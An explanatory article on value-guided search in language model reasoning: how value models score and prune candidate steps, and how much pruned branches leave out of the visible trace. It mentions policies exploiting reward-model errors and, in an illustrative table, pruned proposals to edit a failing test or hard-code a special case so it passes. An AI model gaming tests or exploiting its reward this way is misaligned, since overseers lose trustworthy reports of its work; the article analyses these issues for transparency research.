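# Pruned reasoning branches in value-guided language model search: what the visible chain of thought leaves out

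## How does a value model steer a language model's reasoning?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It tends to do better on hard questions when it first writes out intermediate steps, and this text before the answer is called its chain of thought. Ordinarily, the model writes a single chain from start to finish, so an early mistake stays in the text and everything later builds on it. Value-guided search addresses this by having the model write several alternative steps or solutions. A second model, the value model, gives each one a numerical score, and a search algorithm uses the scores to choose which to continue and which to abandon. The user typically reads only one path at the end.

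The language model that writes the steps is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Each step or path it proposes is a *candidate*. The *value model* is a trained model that scores partial or finished paths so that they can be ranked. The *search tree* contains all the candidates for one question, with their scores and parent-child links. A candidate becomes a *pruned branch* when the search stops extending it or selects others instead. The *surviving trace* is the single path left at the end.

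### What the number means

Value models come in two main kinds. An *outcome value model* predicts whether a partial path will end in a correct answer, while a *process reward model* scores whether each step is correct. To build either kind, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small network that outputs a score. The two kinds differ in the labels used to train them.

Final answers give the cheapest labels. A program compares the answer at the end of a solution with the known one and records 1 or 0. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual training loss for this case. If $r$ is the model's score, between 0 and 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the label, the loss is

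$$-[\hat{y}\ln r + (1-\hat{y})\ln(1-r)].$$

A score of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 if the path turned out correct and 2.30 if it turned out wrong, so training pushes the score toward the probability of success.

To score partial paths, the value model also needs to train on them, and rollouts provide the training data. A rollout continues a partial path to a final answer. If the policy completes the same partial path eight times and gets the right answer six times, the path's estimated value is 6/8, or 0.75.

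Labels for single steps are harder to get. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier methods. Lightman and colleagues had human experts label every step, another group had a language model do it, and Math-Shepherd's labels came from running several rollouts from each step. The literature tends to group all three under "process reward model", although the labels mean different things. Liu and colleagues point out that a step label can stand for the step's expected contribution to the final answer or for its local correctness. By the definitions above, Math-Shepherd is closer to an outcome value model that gives its scores at step boundaries.

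The choice of training labels affects which steps get pruned. Suppose a step contains an arithmetic slip that the policy usually corrects two lines later. A human expert would label the step 0 because it is wrong. Rollouts from the same step might succeed six times in eight, which would give it a label of 0.75. A search guided by the human labels would probably drop the step, while one guided by the rollout labels might well keep it.

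### Best-of-n

The simplest algorithm does no searching along the way. The policy writes $n$ complete paths $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ for a question $x$, independently of one another. The value model scores each, and the algorithm returns

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{i} V(x, y_i).$$

Pruning happens once, at this comparison, after the policy has generated all $n$ paths. The user receives the top-scoring path and its answer. The $n-1$ pruned paths are also complete solutions with their own answers.

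A common variation is to choose the answer by weighted majority vote, which adds up the scores of the paths that end in each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. For example, a search might finish four paths: one scores 0.90 and ends in 12, two score 0.62 and 0.55 and both end in 15, and the last scores 0.20 and ends in 9. Best-of-n returns 12. A plain majority vote, which ignores the scores, returns 15. The weighted vote also returns 15, because 0.62 + 0.55 = 1.17, which is more than 0.90. The user may then read the path that scored 0.62, but the weighted vote returned 15 only because a second path, which the user doesn't see, also ended in 15.

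### Step-level beam search

Beam search applies the value model while the paths are still growing. The policy proposes $K$ candidates for the next step, the value model scores them, and the search keeps the best $b$ and deletes the rest. The policy then extends each of the $b$ survivors, which gives a new set of $K$ candidates, and the cycle repeats until the paths reach an answer. An invented run with $K=4$ and $b=2$ shows the bookkeeping:

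| Round | Candidates and scores | Kept | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.71, B 0.64, C 0.62, D 0.15 | A, B | C, D |
| 2 | A1 0.55, A2 0.48, B1 0.81, B2 0.77 | B1, B2 | A1, A2 |
| 3 (finished) | B1a 0.93, B1b 0.40, B2a 0.88, B2b 0.71 | B1a, B2a | B1b, B2b |

If the search ends by taking the highest score, the user reads only B, B1 and B1a, three of the twelve steps the policy wrote. B therefore seems to have been the plan from the start. The search drops branches at the end of every round, after ranking their scores. It dropped C in round 1 by a margin of 0.02, and because the policy never extended C, nobody knows where it would have led. A had the highest score after round 1, but the search dropped it in round 2 because both of its continuations scored below both of B's.

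*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-cited version of this procedure. The paper tests it on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed possible next equations, and the search kept the best five candidates at each of three steps. GPT-4 also scored the candidates, in place of a trained value model, by responding three times to a prompt that asked it to label each partial solution "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It solved 4% of the puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought, 45% with a tree search that kept one candidate per step, and 74% with the search that kept five. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after their first equation, which explains much of the benefit of dropping bad first steps. The paper also describes a depth-first version, which follows the most promising path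 until the score falls to a fixed threshold or below, then prunes everything under that point and returns to the parent. This version prunes a branch because its own score is too low, whereas beam search can drop a good candidate because others score higher.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs. It spreads a budget of simulations unevenly over the tree and revisits earlier choices as evidence comes in. Language model researchers borrow most directly from the version in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Each simulation has four parts.

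1. *Select.* Starting at the root (the question plus any text already fixed), the search walks down the tree. At each node $s$ it takes the candidate $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

2. *Expand.* At a node with no children, the policy writes several candidate next steps.
3. *Evaluate.* The value model scores the new position. Older versions of the algorithm play the game out to the end at this point, which for a language model means a rollout.
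4. *Back up.* The search carries the new score $v_{\text{leaf}}$ to every node on the way back to the root. For each candidate on that path it updates the average and then adds one to the visit count:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{Q(s,a)\,N(s,a) + v_{\text{leaf}}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score found so far below candidate $a$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through it, $p(a)$ is its probability under the policy, and $c$ is a constant. The first term of the selection formula favours candidates that have scored well, and the second favours those with a high probability under the policy and few simulations so far.

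Suppose that after ten simulations, candidate X has 6 visits, an average score of 0.50 and a policy probability of 0.5; Y has 3 visits, an average of 0.60 and a probability of 0.3; and Z has 1 visit, an average of 0.30 and a probability of 0.2. With $c=1$, the formula gives 0.73 for X, 0.84 for Y and 0.62 for Z, so the eleventh simulation goes through Y. If the new position below Y scores 0.20, Y's average drops to (0.60 × 3 + 0.20)/4 = 0.50. The formula then gives 0.74 for X and 0.70 for Y, so the next simulation goes through X.

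During the search, weak candidates stop receiving visits but stay in the tree. The search discards branches when its budget runs out and it commits to a step. It usually picks the step with the most visits, but it can instead sample a step with probability proportional to $N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where a lower $\tau$ favours the most-visited step more strongly. The other candidates are then dropped, along with everything the policy wrote beneath them, and the chosen step becomes the new root. The user eventually receives the sequence of chosen steps. In the example, a search that stopped after ten simulations would have picked X, with six visits, over Y, which had the better average. Visit counts depend on the value model's scores, the policy's initial probabilities and the point at which the budget ended, so a branch can lose for reasons other than a lower score.

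*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, treats the version with a learned value function as a popular extension of the basic algorithm. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaZero-style search on Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, with one sentence or line as the unit of search. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.0% with a small search budget to 56.7% with a medium one, then fell to 53.6% with a large one. In trees that ended in wrong answers, they found that the search had concentrated its visits on a few candidates and neglected others that may have been better.

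ReSCALE, the remedy from Ugadiarov and colleagues, changes how the search picks among candidates but leaves the policy and the value model unchanged. At the root, it eliminates candidates in rounds. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half, gives the remaining four two each and drops half again, then gives the last two four each and keeps the better one. It ranks candidates by the sum of the log of the policy's probability, a random number, and the value multiplied by at least 50. A gap of 0.1 in value therefore changes the score by at least 5, which usually outweighs the random number. Randomness matters more early on, when the search may have to cut its list of candidates before it has any simulation results. ReSCALE reached 58.4% on GSM8K at the large budget, and 85.3% on the Game of 24, against 82.9% for the standard search.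 Ugadiarov and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the halving. In a separate GSM8K test, accuracy fell by 4.7 points without the halving and by 1.7 without the random numbers. The experiment complicates any explanation of a pruned branch, because the same policy and value model can leave a different survivor when only the selection rule changes.

### Value-Guided Search, a working system

Wang and colleagues built a system with these parts at a realistic scale. Its value model is an outcome value model, as defined here, with 1.5 billion parameters. To train it, they took about 50,000 mathematics problems and had four DeepSeek models of different sizes write 14 solutions in total to each. They cut every solution at four random places and had the smallest model write a new completion from each cut, giving 56 rollouts per problem. They then removed the roughly 10% of problems on which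 all 56 rollouts failed, which left about 45,000 problems and 2.5 million labelled traces.

A checking program labelled each rollout correct, incorrect or incomplete (too long to finish). The value model learned to predict the label from the text up to any token of the rollout, which is why Wang and colleagues call it a token-level model. It needs no definition of a "step", a real advantage with long reasoning texts, where a line break may fall in the middle of a thought. Its score is the predicted probability of "correct":

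$$V(x,y) \approx P(\text{correct answer} \mid x, y, \text{ the small model writes the rest}).$$

The score estimates how well a 1.5-billion-parameter model would do from this point, even when a larger policy model generates the text.

The search is a beam search over blocks of 4,096 tokens, several pages of text each. The policy writes two continuations of every partial path, and the search keeps the higher-scoring half of all the continuations. For larger budgets, Wang and colleagues split the work into several independent searches so that the paths do not all start from the same few openings. A path can run to 16,384 tokens, or four blocks. With a budget of 256, the policy can therefore write up to 1,024 blocks for one question, and the user reads at most four of them. Up to 128 finished paths go into a weighted majority vote, and the system returns one of the paths that reached the winning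 answer.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows a rejected block. The problem asks for the probability that a lottery player won the grand prize, given that the player won a prize. The rejected block omitted the case of exactly three matching numbers. It included a remark that the totals did not add up, followed by a wrong correction that led to an answer of 187. It scored 0.009, while the selected block scored 0.996 and reached the correct answer, 116. The value model output only these two scores, and the researchers identified the error by reading both blocks.

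Plain majority voting is the natural yardstick, because it spends the same number of generations and uses no value model. These are average accuracies over four high school mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025:

| Policy | Budget (generations) | Majority vote | Value-Guided Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

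Value-guided search with the 1.5B policy reaches 45.7% accuracy at a budget of 256, according to the results table, though the paper's abstract gives the budget as 64. A single attempt by the same policy averages 19.4%, and a weighted vote over complete, independent paths reaches 43.2%, so most of the improvement comes from making many attempts, and pruning along the way adds 2.5 points. That gain seems to come from the value model's choices, because accuracy was lower across budgets when Wang and colleagues picked the intermediate blocks at random and kept the same final vote. The advantage shrinks with the 14B policy, and on AIME 2025, one of the four competitions, majority voting beat the search by 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning differs from the reasoning the value model was trained on.

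The search matches the accuracy of majority voting with considerably less compute, and its answers are about 12% shorter than the base model's. Wang and colleagues estimate that, for a 1.5B policy, scoring takes 0.024% as much arithmetic as writing, which looks far too low. Their calculation counts one token per scoring call, but a model has to process all 4,096 tokens of a block before it can score the block. Counted that way, a 1.5B value model does roughly as much arithmetic as a 1.5B policy and about a tenth as much as a 14B one. Reading a block is still much faster than writing it, because the model can process the tokens in parallel.

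### Tree of Thoughts, Q* and the guesswork of 2023

Tree of Thoughts appeared in May 2023, and six months later a news story brought the idea to a far wider audience. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who described a letter from staff to the company's board. One of them also described a project, Q*, that could solve mathematics problems at grade-school level. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the abilities, and a source of The Verge denied that the board ever got such a letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. The Reuters story mentions neither a search tree nor a value model. Outsiders inferred these from the name, which suggests both Q-values, the estimates of future reward in reinforcement learning, and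 A*, a classic search algorithm. Lambert (2023), in *The Q*, hypothesis*, made the most detailed guess, that OpenAI was using process reward models to score trees of reasoning steps and then training on the results. Though only a hypothesis, it combined two published methods that already worked on mathematics, and it raised the prospect of giving language models the kind of look-ahead that had made game-playing programs so strong. That is a good part of why value-guided search drew so much attention afterwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would say only that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak", in an interview quoted in BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?*. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati later reported in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* that the project had a new code name, Strawberry. OpenAI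 released Strawberry as the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, according to Metz (2024) in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*.

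## Which systems choose among hidden reasoning paths?

Since o1, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described systems that follow several reasoning paths at once for a single question and return one answer. To reach that answer, a system can rate each path with a learned scorer, take a vote among the paths, have another language model judge them, or have the model that wrote them merge them. Only the first method is value-guided search in the strict sense.

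In commercial products, choosing among hidden reasoning paths is mostly an optional extra. OpenAI offers it as a "pro" mode for difficult tasks, with a standard mode as the default. Google launched its version, Deep Think, for subscribers to its Ultra plan and gave them a fixed number of prompts a day, according to *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. Most everyday chatbot answers therefore probably come from a single chain of thought, and parallel paths are more likely when people pay extra for help with hard questions.

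### Systems with a learned scorer

The most specific account from a large developer is Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking*, published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic's researchers sampled independent chains of thought for each question and used a learned scoring model to pick the best. The method scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 96.5% on the physics questions. Accuracy kept rising past the point where majority voting levelled off.

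The experiment used the compute of 256 samples, each with a thinking budget of up to 64,000 tokens. That allows up to 16.4 million tokens for one question, though Claude generally uses less than its full budget. Someone who read only the selected chain would see one of 256 paths.

Anthropic did not offer this method in the deployed model. Customers got one chain, which they could read in raw form except where Anthropic encrypted potentially harmful passages. Anthropic also named majority voting and a second copy of Claude as possible selectors. It did not explain how it had trained the scoring model, so we don't know whether that model was an outcome value model or a process reward model. The result is good evidence that Anthropic had a working scorer in early 2025, but it is no evidence that Anthropic used a scorer to choose any answer a customer received.

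The developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, published much more about their scorer, which they call a critic. They tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with unit tests to check each fix. Wang (2025) reports in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* that the agent solved 60.6% of the issues with one attempt each. It solved 66.4%, or 29 more issues, when the critic chose among five of its attempts at each issue.

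The team built the critic from a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They ran the agent on training tasks and gave the last action of each attempt a label of 1 if the finished code passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. Each earlier action then got the label of the action after it, multiplied by 0.99:

$$r_t = 0.99\, r_{t+1}.$$

An action fifty steps before a successful finish therefore has a target of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and every action in a failed attempt has a target of 0. By the definitions used so far, the critic is an outcome value model, but its score mixes the chance of success with the distance to the finish. A score of 0.61 could mean that success is certain but fifty actions away, or that the attempt is on its last action and has a 61% chance of success. OpenHands compares only complete attempts, so this ambiguity matters less than it would if the agent used the scores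 partway through a task, a possibility that Wang finds exciting.

Other teams on the same benchmark had prompted a general-purpose model such as Claude to rank the attempts. Wang found a trained critic more effective but published no figures for the comparison. OpenHands also made the critic public, so anyone who has kept the unselected attempts can rescore them.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts

Some of the enthusiasm for value models had already faded by then. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on R1, a reasoning model it had trained largely by reinforcement learning. The report briefly described two methods that had not worked.

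When DeepSeek tried a process reward model, it found it hard to define a single "step" in general reasoning. It was also hard to judge whether a given step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling did not scale. During training, the policy tended to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to stop this took more compute.

The other was Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek had the policy model tag its reasoning steps, used a value model to guide a search over them, and trained both models on the results. Text branches far more widely than chess, so DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each node, which left the policy stuck in mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, so its errors directly made the text worse, and DeepSeek could not easily make it accurate enough.

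DeepSeek reported that process reward models were good at reranking finished answers and could assist a guided search, and that tree search could improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand. It could not use these tools to train a better policy with an acceptable amount of computation. People sometimes cite these results as proof that search does not work for language models, but DeepSeek's conclusions were narrower. Still, R1 performed very well without these tools, and many later reasoning models have tried out alternatives inside one long chain of thought.

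External search remained in use in formal theorem proving. AlphaProof, part of the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, runs an AlphaZero-style search over proof steps in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Search suits this setting unusually well because Lean defines what a step is and rejects invalid ones, which removes two of the difficulties DeepSeek met with ordinary text.

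### The return of parallel paths

In a standard language model, the computation for attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones) grows with the square of the text's length, which makes long single chains computationally demanding. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*. At ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's parent company, a single training step took roughly four hours on 256 A100 chips once their model's chains averaged about 100,000 tokens, so they spread the reasoning over many shorter paths.

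Their system starts 16 independent threads on a competitive programming problem. In each thread, the model writes a solution and then judges it several times. If every verdict is favourable, the thread stops. Otherwise, the model reads a randomly chosen unfavourable verdict and revises its solution, for up to 16 rounds. Finally, the system ranks the solutions from all threads by their number of favourable verdicts and returns the top one. It can produce up to 256 solutions per problem and uses 7.6 million tokens on average. The answer it returned was correct about as often as the underlying model solved a problem at least once in 16 separate attempts, and the system beat GPT-5 at its high setting on a set of 456 hard problems.

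Zhang and colleagues took the vote over the judge's verdicts because an ordinary majority vote requires correct answers to match, as numerical answers do, and two correct programs may look nothing alike. Unlike a value model, the judge writes an analysis averaging about 10,000 tokens before each verdict, so a rejected solution often comes with written criticism. But training rewarded only the verdict, so an analysis that contained errors could still earn full reward. By the end of the judge's training, about 11% of the solutions it approved were wrong.

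Even with written verdicts, the text does not always show why a solution was rejected. If one thread's original solution and another thread's third-round revision both receive unanimous approval, the system returns the original because it breaks ties in favour of earlier rounds. The revision is rejected even though the judge found no fault in it. Zhang and colleagues chose this tie-breaking rule because a revision based on a mistaken verdict can spoil a correct solution.

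The ByteDance system compares complete solutions and does not prune partial ones. It returns to the older, simpler idea behind best-of-n and adds revision. Zhang and colleagues list two extensions for future work, learned ranking models and tree search in which verdicts decide which branches to drop.

Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that Google DeepMind built on Deep Think, also relies on written judgments. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, describe a verifier that reads each candidate solution. A correct solution becomes the output, one with small errors goes to a reviser, and a critically flawed one makes the agent start again. The verifier assesses each candidate separately, whereas beam search ranks candidates against one another. Google has published prompts and outputs from this work, but it is unknown whether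 these include the discarded candidates.

### What Google and OpenAI disclose

Google describes Deep Think itself much more vaguely. In its announcement, Google says the mode generates many ideas at once and considers them together, "even revising or combining different ideas over time", before it reaches an answer, but does not give the number of paths or the rule for choosing among them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the same mechanism as "parallel thinking" that tests multiple hypotheses. If the model does combine ideas, part of a draft can reach the answer while the rest disappears, which makes the distinction between a pruned branch and the surviving trace less clear.

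Google has released little more detail about later versions. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting applied when the model is used, and Google credits the Gemini 3 version's benchmark scores to "advanced parallel reasoning". The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists results and applications without explaining the method. It is unclear whether Deep Think uses a learned scorer.

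Hidden selection also complicates benchmark comparisons. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the Google card lists 60.7% for Deep Think and 16.7% for OpenAI's o3. The o3 figure, which Google took from the website MathArena, is the best of 32 attempts. The Deep Think figure comes from single runs, but each run already contains an undisclosed number of parallel paths.

OpenAI has confirmed that it uses parallel paths but has disclosed little else about them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model run with parallel test-time compute, which is extra computation spent on several paths at once. OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's and tests Pro separately only where it thinks parallel compute could change the risk.

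With GPT-5.6, pro became a mode that developers can switch on for any model in the family. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says that the mode applies "more model work" before returning a single final answer, and that developers don't need to ask for several candidate answers. The guide does not specify how many paths the mode runs, what selects among them, or whether the work is still parallel. OpenAI lists pro mode as a supported feature of GPT-6.

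A pro-mode customer sees even less than the user of a research system that displays its surviving trace, because OpenAI hides the raw reasoning tokens in its API, including those of the selected path. The customer's bill does reflect the extra work, since OpenAI adds all of its tokens to the reported usage. A developer could run the same question with and without pro mode and compare the totals. The ratio would indicate how much more the system wrote, but not whether it wrote ten short paths or two long ones. The Decoder noticed that an OpenAI paper gave an average of about 33,200 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting but no figure for the Pro runs. The researchers explained that no comparable count was available, while The Decoder suspected that OpenAI did not want to share one.

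OpenAI's multi-agent feature, in beta for GPT-5.6 and also supported by GPT-6, discloses more. A root agent gives tasks to subagents, which can create their own subagents, and then combines their work into one answer. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once, with no fixed limit on the total. They usually divide up a job, but OpenAI's *Multi-agent* also recommends the feature for comparing hypotheses and exploring separate approaches to one problem, where some of the work will probably not be used in the answer. The developer can log the text that each subagent outputs and a record of which agent created or interrupted which. The messages between agents are encrypted, and summaries of the reasoning are unavailable in this mode. A log could therefore show that two subagents reached opposite conclusions and that the root agent adopted one, but not why. OpenAI's sample code shows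 the user only the root agent's text and sends the subagents' text to a separate log.

Google is moving in a similar direction with Gemini 4. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes the model as an orchestrator that can direct subagents working in parallel. International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* reports that, with Gemini 4 Carbon, Google previewed /swarm, a feature that turns one prompt into a team of agents that users can watch in real time. This lets users see more than Google has described for Deep Think, but watching the agents does not by itself explain why the system kept one agent's result over another's.

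The companies can see more of the reasoning than their customers can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors full trajectories, including chains of thought, when it uses the model internally. In pro mode, a "full trajectory" could mean every parallel path or only the selected one.

| System | What selects | Number of paths | What is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, research setting | Learned scoring model | Compute of 256 samples | Benchmark results; not offered to customers |
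| OpenHands with critic | Learned critic | Up to 5 attempts | Selected solution; critic is public; access to other attempts unknown |
| ByteDance Seed system | Count of the model's own verdicts | 16 threads, up to 16 rounds each | Selected program; access to the rest unknown |
| Aletheia | Language model verifier | Unknown | Final output; access to rejected candidates unknown |
| Gemini Deep Think | Unknown; may combine ideas | Unknown | Final answer; access to other paths unknown |
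| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, pro mode | Unknown | Unknown | Final answer and total token count; raw reasoning hidden |
| OpenAI multi-agent | Root agent merges results | 3 active subagents by default, no fixed total | Developers can log subagents' output; messages between agents encrypted |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, /swarm preview | Unknown | Unknown | Users can watch the agents in real time |

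## What does the surviving trace leave out, and did it affect the answer?

Suppose a coding model has to deal with a failing test. The test gives a date parser the text "03/04/2025" and expects 3 April, but the parser returns 4 March. At each of three steps, the policy proposes four candidates, a value model scores them, and the search keeps the highest-scoring one. The scores below are illustrative.

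| Step | Kept | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the parser 0.71 | Ask the user which behaviour is intended 0.69; rewrite the module 0.40; edit the test so that it passes 0.12 |
| 2 | Read dates as day-first 0.78 | Add a setting for date order 0.70; guess the order from other dates in the file 0.52; add a special case for this one date 0.10 |
| 3 | Run all the tests 0.90 | Run only the failing test 0.84; finish without testing 0.31; undo the change 0.05 |

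The user reads three of the twelve steps the policy wrote: fix the parser, read dates as day-first, and run all the tests. They make a sensible plan, and the system carried out each of them.

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that works in much the same way. At each step, a policy proposed four actions, a trained critic (an outcome value model in the terms used here) scored them, and the agent ran only the top one. On 50 real software issues, this raised the success rate from 22.8% to 32.4%. Picking the best of ten such runs raised it to 44.1%. The largest configuration used eight candidates per step and 15 runs per issue. If those runs were of similar length, the winning run would show only about one in 120 of the proposed actions.

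### What is missing

Most obviously, the surviving trace omits the alternatives. In the example, the nine pruned candidates include a proposal to ask the user and a proposal to tamper with the test. Both show what the policy can propose, but neither appears in the surviving trace.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes real examples with the pruned candidates, though there a second language model reads all the candidates and picks one, instead of a value model. In one task, an agent had to make a program work with a newer version of NumPy, a mathematics library, and keep the program's own tests passing. One of those tests failed. All eight candidates for the next action described the failure as unrelated to the NumPy fixes, and five of them went back to checking things that already worked. The selector picked a candidate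 that opened the failing code, and the agent went on to pass. Anyone who read only the executed actions would see an agent that investigates failing tests and would not know that most of its proposals ignored this one.

In another task, the omission makes the policy look worse than it was. The agent had to merge three data files and label the values source_a, source_b and source_c in a report. Six of eight candidates used those labels. The selector instead chose one that used a, b and c, because it would also run its script immediately, and the attempt failed. Without a selector, the same policy passed this task in all four runs. A reader who saw only the failed attempt would probably conclude that the policy had misread the instructions.

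Beyond these individual cases, Bhandari and colleagues found that the selected actions overall included more edits and tests, and fewer commands that only read files, than a random pick from the same candidates. The surviving trace is therefore a biased sample of what the policy tends to do.

The trace also omits the scores, including the 0.02 gap between fixing the parser and asking the user. A gap that small is weak evidence of which candidate was better. If the scores were success rates from rollouts, reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.02 would take about 1,050 rollouts of each candidate, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 4,200. A trained value model always gives the same text the same score, but that score can easily be off by more than 0.02. The winning score also tends to be too high, because taking the maximum favours candidates that the value model has overrated.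 Zainullina and colleagues saw a version of this effect, in which the critic's average scores for failed runs rose when it chose the actions.

Even with all twelve scores, a reader would need the selection rule to know how likely each choice was. If the search always takes the highest score, it is certain to choose "fix the parser". *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a method for coding agents, describes a softer rule that multiplies each candidate's probability under the policy by $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores count. With equal policy probabilities and $\beta = 10$, the search would fix the parser 54% of the time and ask the user 44% of the time. When the search chose to fix the parser, the surviving trace would look the same under either rule.

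The choice of scorer also matters. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) kept a 9-billion-parameter policy model fixed and changed the model that chose among its eight candidates. The agent completed 50.0% of tasks without selection, 51.0% when the small model chose from a single list of its own candidates, and 68.0% when the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose in the same way. In a separate comparison on stored runs, the small model's top candidate matched GPT-5.6 Sol's in only 38.5% of situations, or 57.8% after training on the stronger model's judgments. These selectors are language models, and value models may agree more or less often. Still, the results suggest that "fix the parser" could easily have lost under a different scorer.

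Finally, the surviving trace omits the reason for the choice. In the example, the value model gives asking the user a score of 0.69 without an explanation. In the NumPy task, the selector had to explain its choice in a sentence or two. It picked the candidate because the task required all tests to pass. The candidate itself had called the failing test unrelated, and the selector's explanation never entered the agent's history. What the agent wrote about this action therefore differs from the system's reason for running it.

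### Two measures of the selection

One way to measure the selection is to count the bits needed to identify the chosen candidates. A reader who has all four candidates from a step, but not their scores, needs up to $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to learn which one the search kept, so three steps take up to 6 bits. The number is lower if the reader can partly predict the choice. For example, a reader who rules out the two weakest candidates in step 1 and considers the other two equally likely needs only 1 bit for that step.

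The other measure asks how far selection changes what the system tends to write. It compares the probability of a text under the search with its probability under the policy alone, and averages the logarithm of the ratio over the texts that the search returns:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{search}}\left[\ln \frac{P_{\text{search}}(y)}{P_{\text{policy}}(y)}\right].$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

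For best-of-n, a short calculation gives its size. Rank all the texts the policy could write by score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given text. One draw from the policy is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws lands below some point $t$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $t^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. With four draws, a text at the 90th percentile becomes 4 × 0.9³ = 2.9 times as likely as before, and a text at the median becomes half as likely. The average logarithm is

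$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For four candidates this is 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits, which comes to about 2.75 bits over three steps. A single choice among 256 complete paths gives 6.6 bits, while naming the chosen path takes 8 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the shift, although many papers have used it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a higher score for 1. The best of four draws is 1 with probability 15/16, which is a shift of 0.66 bits, while the formula gives 0.92. With 256 draws, the formula gives 6.6 bits, but the true shift is almost exactly 1 bit and can never exceed that, because the probability of 1 can at most double.

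The formula is close to exact when every possible text is improbable. If no text has a probability above $\delta$, the error with $n$ draws is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. For 256 draws and a $\delta$ of one in a billion, this limit is about 0.0001 nats. A reasoning step of several sentences will usually meet the condition, because there are so many ways to word it. A short factual answer may not. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula's value was clearly too high at around 20 draws for the question "What is the capital of France?"

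Their multi-step result supports the figure of 2.75 bits. If the search draws $n$ independent candidates at each step and keeps one, the total shift is at most the single-step bound times the expected number of steps. The example has exactly three steps, so the ceiling is 3 × 0.92 bits.

Much of that shift may be in the wording. Suppose the policy proposes some version of "fix the parser" half the time, and the value model always scores those versions highest. The choice of plan then follows the 0-or-1 model, and four draws shift it by 0.66 bits. The rest of the shift in that step is between different wordings of the same plan.

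The difference between the two measures is clearest when the policy writes the same text four times. Naming the chosen copy still takes 2 bits, but the divergence is zero because selection has changed nothing. Those 2 bits identify one candidate among the four that the policy happened to draw, while divergence measures how much selection changes the output. Divergence is therefore the better measure of how far selection altered the system's behaviour, and naming is more useful for working out what a record of the choices would need to contain.

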